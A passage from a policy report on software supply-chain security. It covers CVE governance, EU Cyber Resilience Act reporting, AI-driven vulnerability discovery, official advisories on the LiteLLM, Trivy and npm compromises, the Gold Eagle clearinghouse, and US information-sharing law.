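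The amendment would place the programme under CISA's authority and replace the current board with a 15-member one. CISA, NIST and the top-level roots would hold up to seven permanent seats. CISA's director would appoint the other members after considering recommendations from Congress, industry and universities, and could dismiss members only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. CISA and NIST would write a ten-year plan to modernise CVE and the National Vulnerability Database. Money for the programme would stay available until spent, and foreign governments could contribute.

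The funding rule most directly addresses the scare of April 2025, although Congress would still have to provide the money. Beardsley likes the idea of a board with real authority over the programme's operator, partly because he wants better data in the records. But he worries that formal US control would encourage other countries to build their own numbering systems, which would undo 25 years of work on a common one. He acknowledges, however, that foreign scientists cooperate happily with NASA and the US weather and ocean agency.

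Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch that oversees CVE, raised a different concern at a conference in August. She said that recognition in law would be helpful but that detailed rules could make the programme slow to adapt. Her example was a new pilot that lets selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their own models find. Because of the pilot, the programme may need AI specialists among its leaders, and a law that fixed the membership of its boards could make it harder to add them. Cerkovnik did not claim that this amendment would block the pilot. Her concern is a fair objection to the 15 seats but has little bearing on the funding rule.

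The amendment has made poor progress. The House Rules Committee, which decides what the chamber may debate, included it in a plan for the defence bill on 29 June, but the House voted the plan down the next day. Government Executive reported in August that the committee had not selected the amendment for debate, so presumably the replacement plan left it out. The House passed the bill on 22 July without a vote on CVE, and the Senate's version did not mention the programme when Beardsley examined it. The proposal could then enter this year's bill only through negotiations between the two chambers. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

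### Compulsory reports in the European Union

Europe has gone further and made some reporting compulsory. *Get Ready*, by the lawyers Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), notes that companies had mostly shared information about vulnerabilities voluntarily. The reporting duties, the first under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, took effect on 11 September 2026. The Act's other main requirements, including drawing up an SBOM, apply from December 2027.

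The reporting duty falls on manufacturers, meaning companies that sell connected hardware or software in the EU under their own name. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), they must report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They don't have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, so researchers and maintainers can still keep one under embargo while they work on a fix.

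The second trigger covers malicious packages, because the Act counts an incident as severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in a product or on its users' systems. A company that shipped the October version of LiteLLM inside a product sold in Europe would very probably have had to report it, even though LiteLLM had no flaw in the ordinary sense.

Article 14 of the Act sets the deadlines:

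- An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning of the problem.
- A fuller notification is due within 72 hours.
- A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, the manufacturer has a month from the fuller notification.

Manufacturers must also tell affected users. They file their reports through a single online platform run by ENISA, which opened on the day the duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Each report goes to ENISA and to the national incident response team (CSIRT) responsible for that manufacturer. That team passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

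A volunteer who publishes a package without making money from it has no duty to report. The Act creates a separate category, the open-source steward, for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to software intended for commercial use. Stewards will have to report only to the extent that they help develop the product. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* includes stewards "once applicable", which will be in December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must also tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could bring maintainers some useful patches, but also more messages to answer.

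The EU's 24-hour reporting deadline gives a company's lawyers little time, but it will seldom help to stop downloads of a malicious package. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM in under three hours both times. The reports are more likely to help afterwards, when agencies need to know which products contained the code and who bought them.

### A list that attackers would like to have

Dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. They warned that government agencies would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which criminals and foreign spies would try to steal. They also feared that some governments would use the flaws for surveillance.

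The Act contains several safeguards. The early warning requires only a little technical detail. The receiving CSIRT can delay passing a report to other countries in exceptional circumstances, and the European Commission adopted more detailed rules on such delays in December 2025. In the most sensitive cases, even ENISA gets only an outline at first. The Commission also said the platform was undergoing security tests before it opened.

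The best reply to the critics is probably that manufacturers report only flaws that someone is already exploiting, so the list is short and at least one attacker knows each flaw on it. The objection still stands, because a second group would want to buy or steal a flaw that another has been using quietly. Delays in sharing reports between countries reduce the number of copies, but someone in government still has the original report.

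Private companies hold far longer lists. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers through this process. Some of the remaining 4,147 will be duplicates or flaws that the maintainers already knew about. But Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity.

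Anthropic publishes a fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, but keeps the finding itself private until the embargo ends. The fingerprint is a string of characters computed from the details of the finding, and nobody can work out the flaw from it. When the embargo ends, Anthropic releases the details, and anyone can check that they produce the same string. This lets the company prove what it knew and when. The fingerprints do not protect the findings from someone who breaks in and copies them.

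### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 partner organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Within weeks, the company said that finding flaws had become easy, but that people could not check, report and fix them fast enough.

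According to the dashboard, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects by November. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and fixed 629 flaws, about one in eight of those reported. The published findings include flaws in runc, which starts containers, and in the database PostgreSQL, both of which AI companies use widely.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without having an outside firm check them, and warns that these may include false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, but each one must be validated by a maintainer, who is often a volunteer, instead of by the finder. In May, several maintainers, who were also receiving poor AI-generated reports from other people, told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to fix.

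Critics doubt that the findings are as valuable as they first seemed. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had already said in May that most of the reports were still within the 90-day embargo and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. That defence was reasonable then but is weaker in November, although many of the reports on the dashboard are recent.

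Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the findings Anthropic had published by September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Ratings that are nearly all "high" give a maintainer with twenty reports little help in deciding which to open first. Garrity also recalls that the lead developer of curl, a tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

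Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings it has had checked are real, because the company had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. This argument is less convincing, because "withdrawn" in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) covers duplicates and entries replaced after an edit, as well as mistakes. The company's rate also includes real bugs that a maintainer will never fix, for example because attackers cannot normally reach the code. Both sides' figures may therefore be right, and a finding that Anthropic counts as real can still be of no use to the maintainer who has to read it. Anthropic has since corrected some of its own numbers, and three of its totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

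The flood also affects the CVE programme. Anthropic's findings have led to 230 CVE records and 503 of GitHub's own advisories. Cerkovnik expects CVE to keep up with the growing volume. She is more concerned about whether organisations can tell which flaws need action within days and which can safely wait for the next major upgrade.

AI may also be making embargoes less useful. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. If maintainers and other researchers are finding the same flaws independently, attackers with similar models can too, and keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects fewer people. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to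 bring in an outside coordinator, and it will publish the flaw at the deadline.

Shorter deadlines will be hard on the maintainers who had asked for more time. To ease the burden, Anthropic promises in its policy to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project, and to include a suggested fix when its tools produce one. It is also working with Alpha-Omega, the fund that pays for PyPI's security specialists, to help maintainers sort through reports. Someone who knows the code still needs to review each suggested fix, since hurriedly accepting patches from strangers could let in one from an attacker.

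## How official warnings are issued and how fast they arrive

A registry usually cannot contact the people who have already downloaded a malicious package, so government agencies try to reach them through advisories.

### How an agency puts a warning together

Private companies do most of the investigation behind official warnings. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Supply Chain Compromise of LiteLLM via TeamPCP Campaign* (2026) cites one source, an analysis by JFrog. NCSC Ireland's *TeamPCP Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) draws on Aikido, Aqua Security, Microsoft, LiteLLM itself and the security journalist Brian Krebs. Even the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) takes its indicators (technical traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints) from a report by Palo Alto Networks.

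Agencies are better placed to collect evidence from victims. The FBI asked for package versions, pipeline logs and any ransom demands, though it said replies were voluntary. NCSC Ireland asked organisations to share what they found so it could track the attack's spread.

One agency normally drafts a joint advisory and the others comment on it. Each agency must agree to the whole text before signing it, so they have to settle any disagreement about who was responsible and remove details that could expose a source or an investigation. A joint advisory therefore usually takes longer than a notice from one agency. The FBI coordinated its TeamPCP notice with CISA but issued it under its own name.

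Many notices carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of sharing rules maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams:

- **Red:** only the individuals who receive the information may have it.
- **Amber:** recipients may share it with colleagues and clients who need it. A stricter version, Amber+Strict, excludes clients.
- **Green:** recipients may share it within their wider professional community, but not publicly.
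- **Clear:** anyone may share it.

The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own, and agencies apply them unevenly. The UAE advisory is labelled White, which FIRST replaced with Clear in 2022, yet its cover forbids use in any "legal or public matter" without the Council's approval. Oregon's state security team gave the label Green to a notice about Trivy, but anyone can read the notice in a mailing list's public archive. This exposure did little harm because the attack was already public.

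### Which warnings are compulsory

Most official warnings only recommend action. The main exception in the United States is an entry in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are exploiting.

| Type of notice | Intended readers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| CISA alert | Any organisation | None |
| Joint advisory | Any organisation, often in several countries | None |
| FBI FLASH, a technical notice about a current threat | Security staff and system administrators | None; readers use it at their own discretion |
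| KEV entry | US federal civilian agencies, though CISA urges everyone to act on it | Binding on those agencies |

A federal law allows the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) states that these directives do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

CISA added the Trivy compromise to its KEV catalog on 26 March 2026. A 2021 directive then in force gave agencies 14 days to deal with most newly listed flaws, so they had until 9 April to follow Aqua Security's instructions or stop using Trivy. GCVE's copy of the KEV entry includes a note that fully fixing the problem required further guidance from the vendor, which in this case meant replacing every exposed secret. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according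 to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

CISA replaced that directive on 10 June. Agencies now set each deadline by answering four questions:

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack?
- Would a successful attack give them total control or only partial control?

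CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. A flaw in the catalog must be fixed within 14 days or, in the more dangerous combinations, within three. Agencies can leave some unlisted flaws until the next major upgrade. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that in CISA's trial at one large agency, 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade.

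The new system is a poor fit for malicious code like Trivy's. CISA rated the compromise as giving attackers total control but not as automatable, according to MITRE's record. Under CERT/CC's table, which was made to help agencies apply the directive, an agency would have three days to fix a publicly exposed system with those ratings and would have to check it for signs of a break-in. It would have 14 days to fix any other system, with no check required. Many build pipelines are not reachable from outside, so they would get 14 days. But the malicious Trivy ran inside the pipeline and sent the secrets out, so hiding the pipeline from the internet did not protect it. Tenable says that every KEV flaw giving total control gets the three-day deadline and the check, but CERT/CC's table contradicts this.

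CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for matching rules, so some private companies will have to comply too. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* says other contractors' contracts may also include the requirements. CISA recommends that agencies decide within two hours of a new KEV entry whether to investigate it, and finish a report on any investigation within 72 hours.

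The catalog is advisory for everyone else, and many organisations are slow to act on it. Tenable cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

### The warnings about LiteLLM

After PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, the Python community's advisory database published the first formal notice at 16:15 UTC on 24 March 2026, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). The notice used a format that security scanners can read.

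The UAE's advisory is dated 25 March. NHS England had issued *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), its cyber alert CC-4761 for the English health service, by 13:25 that day, when the alert was last edited. Neither document gives the time it was first published, so either could have come first.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or action | Time since quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March, about 13:11 UTC | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM | – |
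| 24 March, 16:15 UTC | Python advisory database publishes its notice | About 3 hours |
| 25 March | UAE Cyber Security Council issues its advisory | 1 day |
| 25 March, 13:25 UTC or earlier | NHS England issues its alert | About 24 hours at most |
| 26 March | CISA adds Trivy to the KEV catalog | 2 days |
| 31 March | NCSC Ireland issues its advisory | 7 days |
| 2 July | FBI issues its FLASH | 100 days |

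None of these government warnings could have prevented a download from PyPI, because PyPI had already stopped the downloads. The early warnings might have prevented some installations from companies' internal copies. The warnings were mainly useful to people who had already run the code.

Those people also had to remove a backdoor, which contacted the attackers' server every 50 minutes and would have remained after they uninstalled LiteLLM. The UAE Cyber Security Council listed the backdoor's files, the commands to stop it and the names of programs it might have left on a company's servers. It also told victims to replace all their credentials. A company that followed this advice on 25 March could have locked the attackers out of accounts they had not yet used.

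The KEV listing was less useful to LiteLLM's users because the entry named only Trivy. By 30 March the CVE record behind it also covered LiteLLM and telnyx, but anyone searching the catalog for "LiteLLM" could easily have missed the connection.

One official warning came before the LiteLLM attack. NHS England's *Aqua Security Trivy GitHub Action Compromised* (2026) advised resetting every secret in any pipeline that had run the malicious Trivy scanner. NHS England last edited the alert at 9:43 on 24 March, 56 minutes before the attackers uploaded the first malicious LiteLLM version. LiteLLM's developers, who are in California, had no particular reason to read alerts for English hospitals, but the same advice was in Aqua Security's own notice. If LiteLLM had followed it and replaced its PyPI key, the stolen key would have been useless, so a warning that came too late for Trivy's users could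 still have protected LiteLLM.

The FBI's FLASH came after 100 days and added little for LiteLLM's users. It listed the fingerprints of two altered LiteLLM files, fingerprints that the UAE had already published in March. It also advised readers to replace credentials exposed during the periods in "the campaign timeline above", but the notice contains no timeline. The FLASH was more useful as an account of the whole campaign, as it covered TeamPCP's later attacks and extortion of victims, and warned that other criminals could use the stolen data long after the theft. The FBI recommended refusing packages less than seven days old, while PyPI suggested three days.

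Official warnings can come on the same day as an attack. On 31 March attackers added a malicious dependency to two versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager*. NHS England (2026) had issued a warning by 14:04 that day.

### The npm worm of September 2025

The security company Socket disclosed an attack on npm on 15 September 2025, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). The malware, a worm known as Shai-Hulud, spread itself by stealing developers' credentials, using them to log in to npm and publishing infected versions of the packages those developers maintained.

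Subscribers received CISA's alert by email eight days later, at 5:03 pm Washington time on 23 September. Australia's national agency seems to have been faster. The reference number of WA SOC's *ASD Publishes Advisory on Ongoing Attack on NPM* (2025), a notice from the state of Western Australia, suggests the national advisory was out by 19 September.

In *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), CISA told organisations to search their projects for affected packages, including transitive dependencies and stored copies. It also recommended replacing all developer credentials immediately, requiring phishing-resistant login methods, blocking connections to a web service the worm used, and removing unnecessary applications from GitHub accounts.

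CISA's advice could have been better in two ways. It recommended pinning packages to "known safe releases produced prior to Sept. 16, 2025", but Socket had disclosed the attack on 15 September, so a reader who relied on the date alone could have chosen an infected version. It also did not mention turning off install scripts, the npm feature that ran the malware when a developer installed an infected package. CERT/CC included that step in its note on 29 September.

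Eight days is a long delay when a worm is spreading, but a late warning could still help. CERT/CC reported on 29 September that the number of affected packages, already over 500, was still growing. A developer who replaced a stolen credential after reading CISA's alert could have stopped the worm from publishing under their name.

### Advisories that software can read

A company with thousands of software components cannot check every advisory against every component by hand. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format that lets software do part of this work. A CSAF file has separate fields for the publisher, sharing label, affected products and versions, and remedy. A program can collect these files from many suppliers, compare them with a company's records and alert staff only when something matches.

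CSAF helps only if publishers fill in its fields well. CERT/CC offers its npm note in CSAF, but the file gives the recommendations as a block of ordinary text, and the note refers readers to Socket's website for the current list of infected packages. A program could file this advisory and forward it to the right team, but someone would still have to read it and look up the packages.

A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement indicates whether a particular vulnerability affects a particular product. Suppliers can publish these statements in CSAF or other formats. The four possible statuses are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". A supplier that lists a product as "affected" should also tell customers what to do.

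Suppose a hospital uses an assistant called Ward Helper, and its scanner raises an alarm because the product contains LiteLLM. Without VEX, someone at the hospital writes to the supplier, whose engineers look up which version they used and write back. If the hospital has forty such products, it does this forty times. With VEX, the supplier checks once and publishes a statement for all its customers. In simplified form, it might read:

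```
Product:        Ward Helper 4.2
Vulnerability:  CVE-2026-33634
Status:         not affected
Reason:         vulnerable code not present
```

The hospital's scanner reads the statement and closes the alarm. The hospital still has to trust that the supplier checked properly.

VEX works less well for malicious code because a VEX statement describes the product, and the theft may have happened in the system the supplier used to build it. On 20 March 2026, LiteLLM could truthfully have declared its package "not affected" by the Trivy compromise, since Trivy was only a tool in its build pipeline. Four days later, attackers used the key they had stolen from that pipeline.

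The status labels in CERT/CC's npm note have a similar weakness. GitHub, which owns npm, is listed as "Not Affected", with a statement that it had resolved the incident. CrowdStrike, a security company whose npm packages the worm had reportedly infected, is listed as "Unknown" because it had not replied. A reader who saw only the labels would learn almost nothing about either company's part in the attack.

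### Are there too many warnings?

Security teams complain that agencies in different countries repeat one another, and some advisories do. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) closely resembles CISA's alert, which has the same title and was published six days earlier. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Aqua Security security advisory (AV26-283)* (2026) lists the affected Trivy versions, reports CISA's KEV listing and otherwise mostly links to other pages.

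Differences between notices can do more harm than the time wasted on repeated ones. CISA reported more than 500 infected npm packages on the day CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) put the number at over 180. NHS England and Snyk gave the same time for LiteLLM's quarantine, 27 minutes later than PyPI's figures imply.

NCSC Ireland's advisory has more serious gaps. Its table of affected products omits Trivy 0.69.4, the version that began the March attack. The backdoor file it lists for readers to check has a different name from the one the UAE listed for LiteLLM. A LiteLLM victim who checked only for the file named in the Irish advisory could have concluded that the machine was clean, although the advisory's list of suspicious web addresses might still have revealed the infection.

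The number of notices from a single agency is more manageable. NHS Digital's *Cyber Alert Feed* (2026) lists ten alerts between 7 and 30 April, or about three a week, nine of them rated medium. One concerned an ordinary flaw in Axios and came two weeks after the alert about malicious versions of the same library. A busy reader could easily have mistaken it for a follow-up to the earlier alert, but the flaw called for updating Axios, while the malicious versions called for a search for stolen credentials. Anyone who follows several agencies has to sort out many more such cases.

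National and specialist versions of a warning can include local contacts and sector-specific explanations that a single global notice cannot. NHS England gives hospitals a telephone number and requires those that find evidence of compromise to report it immediately. The FBI directs American victims to their local field office. WaterISAC's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* (2026), from a warning-sharing group for water utilities, explains why an attack on developers' tools matters to organisations that may not think of themselves as software users.

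These examples suggest that agencies should avoid copying technical details that can change or contain mistakes, though they do not measure how often repetition causes people to miss a warning. NHS England's Trivy alert is a good model. It gave the essential advice and a local contact, warned that the facts might change quickly, and sent readers to the Trivy project's advisory for the affected versions and hours of exposure.

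## Standing bodies for sharing information, and the law that protects it

Attackers can read public advisories, so agencies and companies leave a good deal out of them. A company that has found malware on its servers may have logs containing customers' names, or may suspect a supplier but not yet have proof. This information could help other victims, but the company will usually share it only in private, and only if its lawyers agree. The United States has several standing arrangements for such sharing, and a 2015 law protects companies that take part.

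### CISA's playbook for AI incidents

In January 2025 CISA published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which it works with companies and other governments on current threats. According to CISA, the playbook explains how members can report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which legal protections apply and what the agency does with a report.

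A company describes what happened, how it noticed and which AI systems were involved. It adds technical traces, such as the web address where malware sent stolen data, and can use a Traffic Light Protocol label to limit who sees the report. CISA checks the information, compares it with other reports and can warn other members.

CISA expects members to send practitioners who know about threat analysis, vulnerability management or incident response, and leaves policy to other councils. Some of the information goes only one way, in emails from CISA.

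All of this is voluntary, so CISA learns only what members choose to tell it. The playbook covers incidents as well as flaws, so it can be used for malicious packages. In March 2026, for example, any member that noticed criminals using a key stolen through Trivy could have warned the others before the attack on LiteLLM.

### Plans for an AI-ISAC

American banks, hospitals and water utilities exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), usually one for each sector. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up together with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, and a Commerce Department body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

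Cybersecurity Dive notes that an ISAC for AI would be the first to cover a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government. The government could then warn other businesses about dangers such as autonomous malware or flaws in AI models.

In February 2026 the plan was still a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official and later its acting director, called the memo "pre-decisional" and said he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said the government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and he hoped to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed "a separate, parallel group".

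A private organisation called AI-ISAC had already launched in October 2025. It is separate from the centre that the Action Plan called for, so companies that join it are not joining a federal programme.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law considers the clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026 similar to the proposed AI-ISAC. Both would connect AI companies with government agencies and the operators of essential services. But an ISAC can pass on warnings about any threat, including an attack in progress, while the clearinghouse deals with vulnerabilities.

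### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse has three tasks:

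- coordinating scans, so that participants do not all search the same code for the same flaws
- finding vulnerabilities and confirming that they are real
- deciding which fixes are most urgent and helping to distribute them

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. It credited open-source partners and infrastructure companies with helping build the system but did not name any. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) said Anthropic was expected to take part. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, an official said Anthropic's Mythos model would help find flaws.

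Reports arrive through VINCE, an online system that CERT/CC runs and CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. Gold Eagle adds software that checks reports, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. CERT/CC then decides which flaws to raise with a maintainer or a company. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that CISA describes the service as a supplement to private efforts.

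The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities, but did not say how many or whether anyone had fixed them. Officials were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found it unclear how much value the programme would create.

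Experts disagree about which of the three tasks are worth doing. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the clearinghouse can coordinate scans only among its own participants. Researchers outside it will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. Participants might still save some computing time, and government agencies could stop duplicating one another's scans.

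Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about validation was "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. That may be true of companies with good models and security staff, but it is less true of the volunteers who receive the reports. For example, a clearinghouse that removed false alarms would have saved curl's lead developer some work on the findings from Mythos.

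Priorities are harder to set centrally. Moussouris points out that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency cannot all patch flaws in the same order, because the same flaw matters more in some systems than in others. But the government may know which flaws foreign spies are using and which industries criminals have begun to target. It can share that information and let each organisation decide what to fix first.

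The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) identifies another open question: how long participants may keep a finding to themselves. Participants could patch a shared library weeks before anyone else knew it had a flaw. Everyone outside the group would stay exposed for longer, and a published patch can help attackers work out the flaw it fixes.

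How well any of this works may depend on funding. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funds for the clearinghouse. Moussouris says CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months for a person to read them.

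### Where a malicious package would fit

The order is worded for flaws that can be fixed with a patch. Even a one-day queue would be far too slow for a malicious package. PyPI quarantined the October release of LiteLLM within an hour and a half of a researcher's report. If the researcher had sent the report only to the clearinghouse, software would have sorted it, and an analyst would then have had to contact someone who could stop the downloads.

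Gold Eagle's organisers do not seem to intend it for such cases. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. A malicious release that people are installing is an active incident, so whoever finds it should report it to the registry first, and victims should report it to CISA or the FBI.

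The clearinghouse could still help after the registry has removed the package. Lorenc thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it. Hospitals and utilities on the same distribution list could receive instructions to replace stolen credentials. The Treasury would first have to treat malware as part of the clearinghouse's job, and urgent warnings would need a way to bypass the queue of flaws.

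It is also hard to tell whether open-source maintainers have any say in how Gold Eagle works. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that one official promised them "full support," and the White House announcement mentions open-source partners, but neither shows that maintainers have a vote or even a regular meeting.

Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) adds that the group includes developers of open-source AI models, but does not name them. American companies that offer such models include Nvidia and Meta. A model developer can assign a security team to the clearinghouse, while a volunteer who maintains a Python library may have only a few hours a week for the whole project.

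*Found fast, fixed slow*, a CyberScoop opinion article from the security company HackerOne, proposes giving industry a structural role in the clearinghouse instead of an advisory one. It also calls for incentives to encourage companies that use open-source code to contribute money, engineers or patches. HackerOne sells services for handling vulnerability reports and could gain from such a design. But the article's reasoning is sound, because a clearinghouse cannot get a flaw in a shared library fixed unless somebody has time to review the patch.

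### What companies risk by sharing

Suppose a bank finds the LiteLLM backdoor on a server. It wants to give CISA the attacker's web address and part of a log, and to compare notes with two competitors. Its lawyers will raise four objections, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has an answer to each. (The law and the agency have the same initials but are separate things. Congress created the agency in 2018.)

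| Risk | What could happen to the bank | What the 2015 law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Customers sue because the log contained information about them | Courts must dismiss a suit over sharing that followed the law's rules |
| Freedom of information | A journalist requests the report from the agency and publishes it | The report is exempt from disclosure |
| Regulatory use | A regulator uses the report as evidence against the bank | Regulators may not use it to take action over the bank's lawful activities |
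| Antitrust | The authorities treat the talks with competitors as collusion | Exchanging threat information for security purposes does not break antitrust law |

The protection has conditions. Before sharing, the bank must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. When it shares with the government, it generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security to be protected from liability. The law covers only sharing, security monitoring and defensive measures, so customers could still sue the bank for having poor security.

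The law is better suited to malicious packages than the clearinghouse is. The law's definition of a "cyber threat indicator" includes not only vulnerabilities but also the methods attackers use to get past security controls and to control infected machines. The web address that the LiteLLM backdoor contacted is a typical indicator.

It is less clear whether the law covers everything companies might do within Gold Eagle. Wiley Rein's lawyers advise participants to check, and suggest that contracts could fill any gaps. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal immigration agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies had little detail about how they are protected when they voluntarily report a flaw. Companies have the most reason to hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet, because a leak would then do the most damage.

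The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that favours decentralised security, thinks the legal obstacles are a myth. Companies that swap file fingerprints learn nothing about each other's prices. The group cites a policy statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and both agencies have held for more than two decades that genuine exchanges of security information do not violate antitrust law.

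This argument is convincing on antitrust, although a policy statement binds private plaintiffs less firmly than a statute does. The argument does not answer the other three objections, because a customer's lawyer or a journalist has no reason to care what the antitrust authorities think.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the 2015 law to last ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Short extensions then kept it in force until 30 January 2026 and later until 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending measure extended it again to 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035.

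Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but new reports have less legal cover. A company that discovers a poisoned package the day after the law expires has to decide quickly whether to share what it knows, because the malware can spread in hours. If Congress restores the law a few weeks later, that will be too late to help with the decision.

The main obstacle to a longer renewal has been Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal, and one official told The Record that without the law Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*,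 counts a handful of lapses in two years and expects Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, to lead the committee in 2027. Paul would then no longer control the committee's agenda, but senators could still object to a renewal.

It is hard to measure how much sharing the lapses prevented. Experts predicted in 2025 that sharing would stop. Some companies then said they would continue sharing, while others declined to answer, according to *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), an article from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington.

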